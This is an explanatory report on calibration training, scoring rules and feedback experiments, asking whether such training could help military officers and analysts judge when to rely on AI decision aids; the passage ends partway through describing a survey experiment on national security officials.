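# Can Scored Feedback Calibrate Reliance on AI Aids? Lessons from Forecasting and Intelligence Analysis

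## What are calibration and appropriate reliance, and how are they connected?

Calibration is the match between how confident people say they are in their judgments and how accurate those judgments are. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many statements an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them prove true. Psychologists have trained forecasters in this skill with a drill in which learners make many judgments, put a probability on each, see the results scored against known answers, and adjust. Military officers now face a related task. They have to decide which identifications, summaries and plans to accept from artificial intelligence (AI) software that is sometimes wrong. Perhaps the same drill could teach them. In an exercise where the instructors know the right answers, officers would accept or override an AI aid's outputs one after another, see those decisions scored,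 and learn when to rely on the aid and when to rely on themselves. Whether this would work depends first on how similar the two tasks are.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Suppose four forecasters state the chance that each of ten road bridges will be open tomorrow morning. Five turn out to be open, four among bridges 1 to 5 and one among bridges 6 to 10.

| Forecaster | Chance stated for each of bridges 1–5 (four open) | Chance stated for each of bridges 6–10 (one open) | Brier score |
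|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Baker | 80% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Clark | 100% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Davis | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |

Baker is perfectly calibrated because four in five of the bridges she gave an 80 percent chance of being open were open, as were one in five of those she gave a 20 percent chance. Clark sorts the bridges exactly as Baker does but claims to be certain of every answer. She is right about only eight of the ten, so she is overconfident, meaning that her stated confidence is higher than her accuracy. Davis is also right about eight but claims only 60 percent confidence in each answer, so Davis is underconfident.

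Adams is as well calibrated as Baker, because he gave every bridge a 50 percent chance of being open and half of them were. But his forecasts are useless to a driver choosing a route. He lacks discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart, which some authors call resolution. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) gives the example of a doctor who assigns every unborn child a 50 percent chance of being a boy. The doctor is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help parents predict their child's sex.

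The Brier score in the last column is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an open bridge coded 1 and a closed one coded 0, so lower scores are better. Baker missed by 0.2 on eight bridges and by 0.8 on the other two, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) ÷ 10 = 0.16. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised the score at the US Weather Bureau because forecasters could do well under older systems by announcing something other than what they believed. His original version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2. Scores in the table are half as large and run from 0 to 1. In his worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Forecasting 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42. Brier also printed a longer series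 of 85 forecasts, in which it rained on only half of the occasions when the forecast chance was 80 percent or more.

Forecasters get the best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe. Suppose Baker believes that a bridge has an 80 percent chance of being open and announces some probability *f*. Her expected score is 0.8(1 − *f*)² + 0.2*f*², which equals (*f* − 0.8)² + 0.16. This is lowest, and therefore best, when *f* is 0.8. If she announced 100 percent to sound decisive, her expected score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.20. A scoring rule is proper if people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe, and strictly proper, as the Brier score is, if no other report does as well.

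A single score can hide very different faults, as the equal marks of Clark and Davis show. Statisticians therefore split it into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + variability

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the share of events given that probability that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those shares and the share of all events that happened. Variability depends only on how common the event is, which the forecaster cannot control. For an event that happens half the time, it is 0.25. Baker's score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.16. Clark has the same discrimination, 0.09, but a calibration error of 0.04, so Clark's score is 0.20.

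Real beginners can do worse than Clark. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), a preprint on teaching calibration, reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells were cancerous. Half of them were. Early on, the novices classified about 70 percent correctly, so they could tell the cells apart to some degree, but their calibration error was around 0.065 and their discrimination around 0.055. Those figures imply a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than Adams would get by saying 50 percent for every image, because the novices' overconfidence cancelled the benefit of being able to tell the cells apart.

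Clark could improve her score without learning anything about bridges. If she lowered every forecast of 100 percent to 80 and raised every forecast of 0 to 20, she would match Baker. This is a bias shift, a uniform move towards less (or more) confidence without a better sense of which cases deserve it. The shift would help people who plan a route using her forecasts, because they would know how much risk they run. But it would not teach her to identify which one of the first five bridges will be closed.

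### Kinds of feedback

Outcome feedback gives the correct answer after each judgment. Clark would learn whether each bridge was open. Performance feedback summarizes the learner's own record. Clark would see that her average confidence was 100 percent and that she got 80 percent right. Stone and Opel add environmental feedback, which is information about the subject itself, such as the fact that low bridges close after heavy rain. They reason that a summary of past performance can lead a forecaster to lower her confidence but contains nothing to help her distinguish one case from another.

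Benson and Önkal, in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, compared three kinds of performance feedback over four sessions of 55 forecasts each. These were summaries of calibration, of resolution and of a third statistic, covariance. Martin and Mandel (2025), in *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration*, tested a summary based on a scoring rule in two experiments, with 610 and 871 participants, and found no gain in calibration. A useful summary also requires a long record. According to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, it often takes 100 judgments or more to estimate how miscalibrated one person is, so the ten bridges illustrate the arithmetic but are too few for a reliable estimate.

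### The four results of a reliance decision

An AI aid is a system that gives a user a recommendation, classification, estimate or plan, which the user may accept or override. Each such choice is a reliance decision. Scoring the decision requires a ground truth, which is an answer to check the aid's output against. Each scored decision has four possible results.

| | The aid's output is right | The aid's output is wrong |
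|---|---|---|
| **The user accepts it** | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) |
| **The user overrides it** | Right advice overridden (under-reliance) | Wrong advice overridden |

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Reliance is a behavior and trust is an attitude, so a person can rely on advice without trusting its source. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts an adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best choice available. In the paper's method, the user answers first, then sees the aid's output, then gives a final answer. Only cases in which the first answer differs from the output are counted, because when user and aid agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the aid. This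 restriction is sensible, but it increases the number of outputs needed. If an officer and an aid disagree in one case out of five, it takes 500 outputs to get 100 informative decisions.

Two of the four results are errors, and there is a term for a persistent tendency towards each. Automation bias is relying on an automated aid more than its performance warrants, so that the user accepts wrong advice that a reasonable check would have caught. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which the user acts on bad guidance, from errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because the system raised no alarm. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, give an example of over-reliance. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before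 running aground.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject an algorithm's advice when the evidence supports following it. Lee and See mention paper-mill operators who refused to use automated controllers. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS *Vincennes*, the American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

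A single error of either kind is weak evidence of a bias. An officer who accepts every output of an aid that is right nine times in ten will accept some wrong advice, but this may still be her best available policy. Judging whether she relies on the aid "more than its performance warrants", as the definition requires, takes a record of many decisions and the aid's true error rate.

### The aids that military staffs use

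The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the most widely used American system for finding targets. It combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders and, according to Kahn and colleagues, uses computer vision to help identify targets. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) reported in September that its users had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000. Harper also reported that, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. Ukraine and Israel have fielded their own targeting and battlefield-data systems.

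Much other use is office work. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offered Google's Gemini first and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the ChatGPT version as a tool for document-heavy unclassified work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. An account published by the Modern War Institute at West Point describes a staff that used an AI tool to read incoming documents and draft the products of mission analysis, the stage at which planners work out what an order requires. Officers still had to check the tasks, assumptions and risks in the draft.

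Opinion is divided on whether AI should draft courses of action, the alternative plans a commander chooses from. In July 2026 the Army tried out COA-GPT, an experimental system for drafting them, at a large exercise in California. The system is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. A brigade that went through a demanding battlefield simulation in Louisiana that April found AI useful for several purposes, Breaking Defense (2026) reported. But it left courses of action to its staff because, in the view of the officer who briefed reporters, large language models handle three-dimensional space poorly.

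Some of these uses are easier to score than others. Identifying a vehicle in a photograph as a tank is either right or wrong. A summary is harder to score because it can be accurate and still leave out the one sentence that mattered, and a plan that nobody has carried out has no known result. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that militaries train operators of AI decision-support systems in the systems' limits and that operators involved in lethal operations take examinations for an official qualification.

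### The analogy and its two routes

A forecaster has to judge how likely they are to be right, while the user of an AI aid has to judge how likely its output is to be right compared with their own answer. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* treats the decision to defer to a model or override it as itself a probabilistic judgment that depends on calibration. If the user's answer has probability *p* of being right, the aid's differing output has probability *q*, and wrongly accepting the output is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the user should accept the output when *q* is greater than *p*.

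Appropriate reliance requires a user to estimate both her own chance of being right and the aid's. Both estimates have to fit the case at hand, including the fact that she and the aid disagree. Suppose an officer is right 70 percent of the time on yes-or-no questions, an aid is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that only the officer is right is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, and the probability that only the aid is right is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The officer is therefore right in only about 37 percent of disagreements. Even if she were perfectly calibrated on her own answers, she would overestimate her chance of being right if she still put it at 70 percent when the aid disagreed.

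Training could improve the comparison in two ways, the first of which is by teaching people how accurate their own judgments are. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, argue that overconfident people may dismiss correct recommendations while underconfident people rely too heavily on wrong ones. If the officer in the example feels 90 percent sure of answers that are right 70 percent of the time, she will override the aid even when she knows its record. Lowering her confidence to 70 percent would lead her to follow the aid instead. An earlier study, *Who Should I Trust* (2023), judged this comparison too hard for people to make unaided and used software to make it, estimating the user's own chance of being right and adapting the interface accordingly. Ma and colleagues note that some users doubted the software's estimate. This is one reason to try teaching people to make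 the estimate themselves.

The other route is better knowledge of the aid. Lee and See use the forecasting terms calibration and resolution to describe trust. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do, and it has good resolution when differences in capability produce matching differences in trust. They add functional specificity, which means trusting a system for some of its functions and not for others. The brigade in Louisiana did this when it used AI for other staff work but refused it for courses of action. Such judgments can become outdated when the model is updated.

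An officer who knows only the aid's average accuracy has to treat all its outputs the same way. To do better, she must know where the aid fails. Suppose the aid with 80 percent accuracy is right in 90 percent of cases in clear weather and 40 percent in fog, that 20 of every 100 cases are foggy, and that the officer is right 70 percent of the time in either. If she accepts everything, she can expect 80 right answers in 100. If she accepts in clear weather and relies on herself in fog, she can expect 86. If training has only made her warier, so that she overrides 20 outputs regardless of the weather, she can expect 78. This is another bias shift, this time in acceptance, and it leaves her worse off than accepting everything. She can reach 86 only because the aid's errors follow a pattern. When errors are random, Schemmer and colleagues point out, the best a user can do is always accept an aid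 that is more accurate than they are on average and never accept one that is less accurate, so practice at telling its outputs apart cannot help.

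## How does calibration training work, and what did it do for forecasters?

A calibration training session takes no more than an afternoon. Psychologists have tested versions of the training since the 1950s. Most have found that it reduces overconfidence, but it has rarely helped people tell one case from another, and some versions have had no measurable effect.

### A training session step by step

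The questions usually have two possible answers, one known to be correct. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, asked whether Las Vegas or Miami has more people, whether Rome or Tokyo is farther from Melbourne, and whether Magna Carta was signed before or after the birth of Mohammed. The learner picks an answer and states the probability that it is right, from 50 percent for a pure guess to 100 percent for certainty.

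Suppose a learner, Evans, answers a block of 100 of these questions. A trainer groups her answers by the confidence she stated and counts how many in each group were right.

| Confidence stated | Number of answers | Number right | Percentage right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 100% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

Evans was 79 percent confident on average and got 66 percent right, so she was overconfident by 13 percentage points. Her Brier score was 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50 percent every time. The trainer plots the last column of the table against the first to make a calibration graph, where a perfectly calibrated person's points lie along the diagonal. Evans's points start on the diagonal and fall to 20 percentage points below it where she was most confident.

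The trainer then tells Evans to say 80 percent when she feels certain, 70 percent when she feels 90 percent sure, and 60 percent when she feels 70 percent sure. If she follows this advice and the next block is just like the first, she will again get 66 answers right, but her Brier score will improve to 0.212, entirely because of better calibration.

Stone and Opel ran their sessions in much the same way, using slides of artworks as the questions. An experimenter spent ten minutes explaining the probability scale and showing sample graphs. The participants then saw 100 slides, at five a minute, and judged which of two historical periods each work came from. Those receiving performance feedback each spent two to five minutes with an experimenter, who explained their personal calibration graph and suggested improvements, mainly to avoid extreme probabilities. The experimenter then asked them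 to repeat the advice in their own words and gave a further short lesson to the few who could not. Everyone in this group kept their graph and notes beside them while they judged another 100 slides. The whole session lasted about two hours.

### Weather forecasters and bridge players

Weather forecasters get something like calibration training in their ordinary work, because they announce a chance of rain and a day later know whether it rained. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, reviewed American programs in which forecasters gave probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. They concluded that forecasters could do this reliably, meaning that their probabilities were well calibrated. *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* analyzed the US National Weather Service's rain forecasts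 and found them relatively well calibrated and unbiased but somewhat lacking in resolution and discrimination.

Bridge is the other standard example. The psychologist Gideon Keren reported in 1987 that expert players were well calibrated when they predicted whether a contract would succeed, while amateurs were overconfident. Bridge players, too, learn the result soon after predicting it.

These professionals may be well calibrated for reasons other than feedback. They know their subject and have chosen to stay in it, and the badly calibrated ones may have left. Stone and Opel contrast meteorology, which trains its students in calibration, with medicine and clinical psychology, which mostly teach the subject itself and whose practitioners are often poorly calibrated. But this contrast can't isolate the effect of training, because doctors may also wait months to find out whether a diagnosis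 was right, or never find out. Field studies of weather forecasters came closer to isolating it. *Impacts of feedback and experience on the quality of subjective probability forecasts* (Murphy, 1985) compared first-year and second-year results from the Zierikzee experiment in the Netherlands. Field studies of this kind found calibration feedback effective, although forecasters in their second year also had another year's experience.

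### Why one round of feedback was nearly enough

Laboratory experiments can separate the effects of feedback from those of professional experience by training people who have no such experience. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, put people through 11 sessions of 200 judgments each. According to Stone and Opel, participants received a calibration graph, a Brier score, and measures of calibration and overconfidence after every session, and discussed them with an experimenter for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, and almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

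The people who took the long course saw only summaries of their own performance, never the correct answer to any question, so they could not have improved by picking up facts. They improved quickly, which suggests that they learned a simple correction like the one the trainer gave Evans. What they learned carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well and did not need the correction.

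Between three months and a year later, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff retested 15 of their 24 trainees on 500 general-knowledge questions. They compared these trainees with 12 untrained people and eight "experts" (themselves, their assistants and other psychologists who had studied probability judgments).

| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points (minus means underconfidence) | 5.7 | −2.9 | −6.8 |
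| Calibration error | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Answers given with certainty | 22.4% | 9.6% | 7.7% |
| Percentage of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Sensitivity to difficulty (1 is ideal) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The trainees had about half the calibration error of the untrained group and claimed certainty much less often. The experts were no better calibrated than the untrained group, because all eight were underconfident. They knew from the research that people tend to be overconfident, and they seem to have overcorrected. A general warning about overconfidence can therefore make people underconfident, since it gives them no measure of their own error.

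The last row of the table gives reason to doubt that the trainees had learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff divided the questions into an easy half, where people got 81 percent right, and a hard half, where they got 58 percent right. Someone fully sensitive to difficulty would be 23 percentage points more confident on the easy half. From the hard half to the easy half, the trainees' confidence rose less than a third as much as their accuracy, a result not significantly different from that of people with no training. The trainees had made a bias shift, lowering their confidence on easy and hard questions alike.

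Lichtenstein and Fischhoff accepted that this might explain the trainees' whole advantage. The test was about as hard as the training, so the correction people learned in training also suited the test. The same people would have been underconfident on a much easier test and overconfident on a harder one. For the correction to work in practice, a trainer would need to know how difficult the real judgments are, or vary the difficulty of the training and show learners a separate record for each level.

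### Feedback on performance and teaching about the subject

Stone and Opel tested whether one kind of training could improve both calibration and discrimination. They randomly assigned 84 students with no background in art history to three groups. Between the two blocks of slides, 29 students received the performance feedback described above. Another 30 heard a half-hour lecture on the features of Classical, Medieval, Renaissance and Impressionist art, took notes and practiced on 20 slides. The remaining 25 did an unrelated task. Half the slides in each block were easy and half were hard.

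| Hard slides, before and after | Performance feedback | Art history lecture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence (percentage points) | 18.8 → 10.6 | 17.6 → 18.4 | 18.8 → 16.8 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Percentage right | 56 → 58 | 57 → 71 | 58 → 60 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.293 → 0.259 | 0.287 → 0.233 | 0.286 → 0.273 |

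Feedback reduced overconfidence, while discrimination dipped slightly, possibly by chance. The students who received feedback largely stopped answering 0 or 100 percent and gave most judgments between 30 and 70 percent. On the easy slides, they went from only 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident.

The lecture did the opposite. Students who heard it got 14 percentage points more of the hard slides right and became better at telling the periods apart, but their confidence rose just as much. On the easy slides, their confidence rose more than their accuracy, and their overconfidence went from 4 points to 11. Stone and Opel regard this as a reasonable mistake, because the students knew they had learned something but had no record from which to judge how much. The same error was less excusable in an earlier study by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp, in which clinical psychologists and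 students became much more confident in their answers about a patient as they read more about him, but hardly any more accurate.

Feedback helped only modestly in this experiment. Even after receiving it, the students had a worse average Brier score on the hard slides than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Compared with students who did an unrelated task, their overconfidence on the hard slides fell by a barely significant amount, and their Brier scores did not improve significantly, although the lecture did produce a significant improvement in Brier scores. For someone who knows little about a subject, half an hour of instruction in it may help more than half an hour with a calibration graph, though Stone and Opel recommend giving both.

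Benson and Önkal tested whether feedback about discrimination improves discrimination among people who forecast the results of football games. Summaries of calibration made the forecasters better calibrated, but summaries of discrimination (resolution) did not improve any measure of performance.

Stone and Opel also measured discrimination carefully, asking people for the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that a work came from the later period. Most studies instead ask people to choose an answer and say how confident they are in it. Suppose a well-calibrated doctor gives some unborn children a 75 percent chance of being a boy and others a 25 percent chance. She can tell the sexes apart to a useful degree. But if a researcher records only her confidence in her chosen answer, every entry will be 75 percent, and she will seem unable to discriminate at all.

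### The Good Judgment Project

These experiments used general-knowledge questions and art slides, and mostly lasted hours or days. The Good Judgment Project tested training with questions about world events, over a much longer period. It was a research team in a forecasting tournament funded by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 of the project's volunteers made on 344 questions over three tournament years of about nine months each. One question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011.

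The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in an online team of about 15. Volunteers completed the hour-long training online before making any forecasts. It advised them to ask how often similar events had happened in similar circumstances, to average several opinions, and to use statistical models where suitable. It also explained how overconfidence and excessive caution each worsen a Brier score, and included a short calibration test in which volunteers stated their confidence in each answer and then saw how accurate they had been.

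| | Average confidence | Forecasts correct | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| In a team, untrained | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Moore and colleagues report in their summary that forecasters were overconfident by about 3 percent overall, and by 1 percent when they had both training and teamwork, but their detailed results put the overall figure at 2.1 percent. Training mainly lowered confidence, while teamwork mainly raised accuracy. The clearest statistical difference was between untrained people working alone and the two trained groups. Among people in teams, the further reduction in overconfidence from training was too small to rule out chance.

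Moore and colleagues call the training "astoundingly effective" because an hour of it halved overconfidence for the following year, with no sign that the benefit faded. For people working alone, overconfidence fell by only about two percentage points, because they had little to begin with. More than a quarter of the volunteers had doctorates, and most spent several hours a week on their forecasts. In a 2014 companion paper, Barbara Mellers and other members of the project reported that training improved individuals' Brier scores in the first two years. Since training raised the share of correct forecasts by less than one percentage point, better calibration probably accounts for much of that improvement. Forecasters were randomly assigned to receive training or not, so the later selection of the best performers as "superforecasters" does not explain the difference between the groups.

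Everyone in the tournament received scores, whether trained or not. Once ten questions had closed, the researchers calculated each person's average Brier score, updated it after every further question, and ranked people on a leaderboard. Because no group forecast without scores, the experiment measured only what an hour of training added to regular scoring. People who received scores but no training were still the most overconfident. Calibration improved over a tournament year, but people with two or three years' experience were no better calibrated than people with one. In Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, too, most of the improvement came early.

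Some overconfidence remained despite all the methods used in the project. Volunteers said they were absolutely certain in 7.8 percent of forecasts, but only 84 percent of these came true, a lower rate than for forecasts made with 95 percent confidence. This drop at the top of the confidence scale appeared in all four groups.

### Where feedback failed

Personal tuition is expensive, so many people have tried to automate it. An app can deliver hundreds of questions and score them instantly. *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. Martin and Mandel also wanted a method that could reach many people without a skilled trainer. Their participants chose which of two urban areas had the larger population and stated their confidence. One group learned after each question whether they had been right,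 and after each block what percentage they had got right. Another group also received a score after each question and a report of their overall overconfidence or underconfidence after each block. The scores were based on the Practical scoring rule, which adapts the logarithmic rule to make scores easier to understand. A control group received neither kind of feedback.

Neither form of feedback improved calibration. More open-minded thinkers were better calibrated overall but did not improve more than others. Earlier researchers had found benefits from training with the same rule, so this failure limits how far those findings generalize. The subject matter cannot explain the failure, because Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's trainees also answered questions about the populations of cities. A lack of summary feedback cannot explain it either, because participants received a summary as well as trial-by-trial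 scores.

Feedback after every trial has also improved calibration elsewhere. *The Impact of Feedback on Perceptual Decision-Making and Metacognition* (Haddara and Rahnev, 2022) reports two experiments in which 518 people in total made visual judgments, about half of them with feedback after each trial. The feedback reduced their response bias, a tendency to favor one answer over the other, and made their confidence better calibrated. But they were no better at the visual task, even after seven days of training, and their metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong, did not improve either. Haddara and Rahnev conclude that feedback helps people adjust their strategy for answering but does not directly improve their perception.

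Stone and Opel suggest why outcome feedback has mixed results. In one experiment they describe, people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned the answers were shocked by how badly they had done and were slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions, while those who didn't were overconfident. In another, feedback on a vocabulary test made people more overconfident, presumably because they thought they were doing better than they were. On this account, seeing the right answers corrects overconfidence only if it gives people an accurate impression of their overall performance. Someone who feels 80 percent sure but gets seven answers in ten right may not notice a problem, because the gap is only one answer in ten.

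The effect of feedback is also hard to measure because people sometimes improve without it. In an experiment reported in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, participants underestimated their own performance by an average of 14.5 points at the start and 6.3 at the end. Underconfidence fell significantly both with and without feedback, and the difference between the two groups was small. Comparing only the first and last scores of the group that received feedback would therefore have overstated the effect of feedback.

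### Which ingredients seem to matter

In the successful training by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff and by Stone and Opel, learners made 100 or 200 judgments before receiving feedback, saw their own record as a graph and discussed it with someone who understood it. Stone and Opel's students also received specific advice and had to repeat it. Martin and Mandel point out that effective methods have usually involved intensive sessions with experienced facilitators, and their own participants had no such sessions. They received a measure of their overconfidence but had to work out for themselves what to do about it.

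The Good Judgment Project's course was online, so a live trainer cannot be essential. The course explained overconfidence and how to guard against it, so explicit instruction may be what matters. But feedback after each trial improved calibration in Haddara and Rahnev's experiments, which suggests that instruction isn't always the deciding factor. Those experiments used visual judgments, which may be a special case because a person makes the same kind of judgment repeatedly and can quickly notice a pattern in the errors.

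The evidence for any one element is therefore weak. None of these experiments compared the same feedback with and without a trainer, a graph or an instruction to adjust, and they differ in their questions, participants and length. A designer of new training would be prudent to include all of these elements, since together they take only a few minutes per person.

The evidence is firmer that feedback on one's own record does not improve discrimination, the ability to tell cases apart. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, Benson and Önkal, and Stone and Opel all looked for an improvement and found none, and Haddara and Rahnev's result for metacognitive sensitivity is consistent with theirs. Stone and Opel know of one exception, from 1988, but they suspect it arose because participants began to use more points on the probability scale, which can raise a person's discrimination score even if they have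 learned nothing. Feedback can still do more than shift bias. In *The effects of feedback on judgmental interval predictions* (Bolger and Önkal-Atay, 2004), people gave ranges within which future values of a series would fall. After feedback, their ranges became better calibrated, and they did not simply retreat to very high probabilities. But in Stone and Opel's experiment, only the people who had heard a lecture on the subject improved at discrimination.

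## Does calibration training give analysts and officers better judgment or only less confidence?

Most participants in those experiments were students or volunteers. Two recent studies tested professionals, one intelligence analysts and the other mainly military officers. Both groups became less confident and scored better overall. But one study happened to include a task on which the trainees had been too cautious from the start, and they got worse at it.

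### A commercial course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested an online course sold by the firm Hubbard Decision Research. An intelligence organization that had used the course requested the study. Seventy Canadian analysts with an average of five years in the profession took part, and most were civilians.

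The course takes three to four hours and has six video modules. Learners judge 100 general-knowledge statements true or false, such as whether Mars is farther from Earth than Venus, and state their confidence in each answer. They also answer 100 numerical questions, such as the year of Shakespeare's birth, by giving a range they are 90 percent sure contains the right figure. They do this in six tests, and after each one they see the correct answers (outcome feedback) and how their results compare with the goal (performance feedback).

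It also teaches two techniques. In the first, the equivalent-bet test, the learner imagines choosing between winning $1,000 if her answer is right and spinning a wheel that pays $1,000 with a probability equal to her stated confidence. If she said 90 percent but would rather spin the wheel, she feels less than 90 percent sure, so she lowers her figure. If she would rather bet on her answer, she raises it. She repeats the choice until she has no preference. The second technique is for ranges. She treats the lower and upper limits as separate bets, each at 95 percent, and moves each limit until she has no preference.

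The equivalent-bet test can move confidence in either direction, but it only matches the number a person states to how sure she feels, so someone who feels sure of wrong answers will still pass. The second technique, the premortem, addresses how sure she feels. The learner assumes that her answer is wrong, thinks of plausible reasons why, and revises it. Someone estimating the population of Toronto might admit that she knows little about the city and widen her range. Learners have no matching exercise in which they assume they are right, so the premortem mostly lowers confidence.

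About a week before the course, the analysts judged 20 true-or-false statements comparing the populations of large urban areas and gave 90 percent confidence ranges for the populations of 20 such areas. They repeated both tasks with new questions, usually within a day or two of finishing the course. Kelly and Mandel measured miscalibration as the gap, in either direction, between a person's average confidence and the proportion of their answers that were right. Across both tasks, it fell from 0.33 to 0.19, a large improvement.

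All of the improvement came from the ranges, which the analysts had made far too narrow before the course and made wider after it. On the true-or-false statements, they were underconfident before the course and significantly more so after it. Their miscalibration on this task also rose, but the rise was not statistically significant.

The two errors nearly cancel in the overall average, which fell from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1. The published averages imply that the analysts were still overconfident by at least about 14 points on the ranges and underconfident by at least 12 on the statements. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only ranges, and harmful if they had tested only true-or-false statements. They had not planned this contrast. They chose the two tasks because the course used the same formats, and they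 expected overconfidence on both.

Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course mainly caused a bias shift. If the analysts had become better at sensing how likely they were to be right, they should have lowered their confidence on the ranges and raised it on the statements. Kelly and Mandel also expected the analysts who gained most on one task to gain most on the other, but found no such correlation.

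The first of these arguments is much stronger than the second. With 20 true-or-false questions, luck alone typically shifts a person's percentage of correct answers by about 9 points on each test, and the difference between two tests by about 13. Individual gains measured this roughly would hardly correlate even if the underlying skill had improved. The two main measures also did not capture discrimination, because both compare a person's average confidence with their overall accuracy. An analyst could have become better at telling her right answers from her wrong ones without changing either measure.

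The study also had no control group. The analysts got 80 percent of the statements right before the course and 76 percent after it, and since their underconfidence grew, their average confidence must have fallen by more than four points. The course is the most likely cause, but confidence might have fallen somewhat on any second test, especially if the new questions felt harder. In Stone and Opel's study, students who did an unrelated task also became slightly less overconfident on their second set of hard slides. Because the analysts' second test came so soon, the experiment doesn't show how long the change lasts.

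The course's content helps explain the result. Its videos warn much more often about overconfidence than about underconfidence, and its tables show two grades of overconfidence but only one of underconfidence. The difficulty of the questions may matter too. The analysts got 80 percent of the test's true-or-false statements right, whereas other participants got about 69 percent right when Kelly and Mandel's team tried out the same statements in an earlier experiment. If the analysts found the course's general-knowledge questions harder than the test, the correction they learned in the course would not have suited the test.

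### Two minutes of reading

A much larger study supports the usual assumption that officials are overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Nearly three-quarters were active-duty military, and all were studying at one of four institutions, such as the US National War College, that train people for senior posts. Between 2015 and 2023 they made 63,130 assessments of uncertainty, such as the chance that NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined.

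Statements that the officials gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 or 58 percent of the time (the article gives both figures). When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68 percent of them scored worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50 percent every time. They also tended to believe whatever statement was put to them. Friedman asked some officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS and others for the chance of the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the two averages totaled 110 percent, when they should not exceed 100.

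Each official could take only one survey, which ruled out the usual cycle of judging, scoring and judging again. Friedman instead gave 689 randomly chosen officials a short text before they began, while 643 others started without it. The text explained that earlier cohorts had been overconfident and that almost all of them would have scored better by being less certain. It included a graph of their results, and officials spent an average of two minutes reading it.

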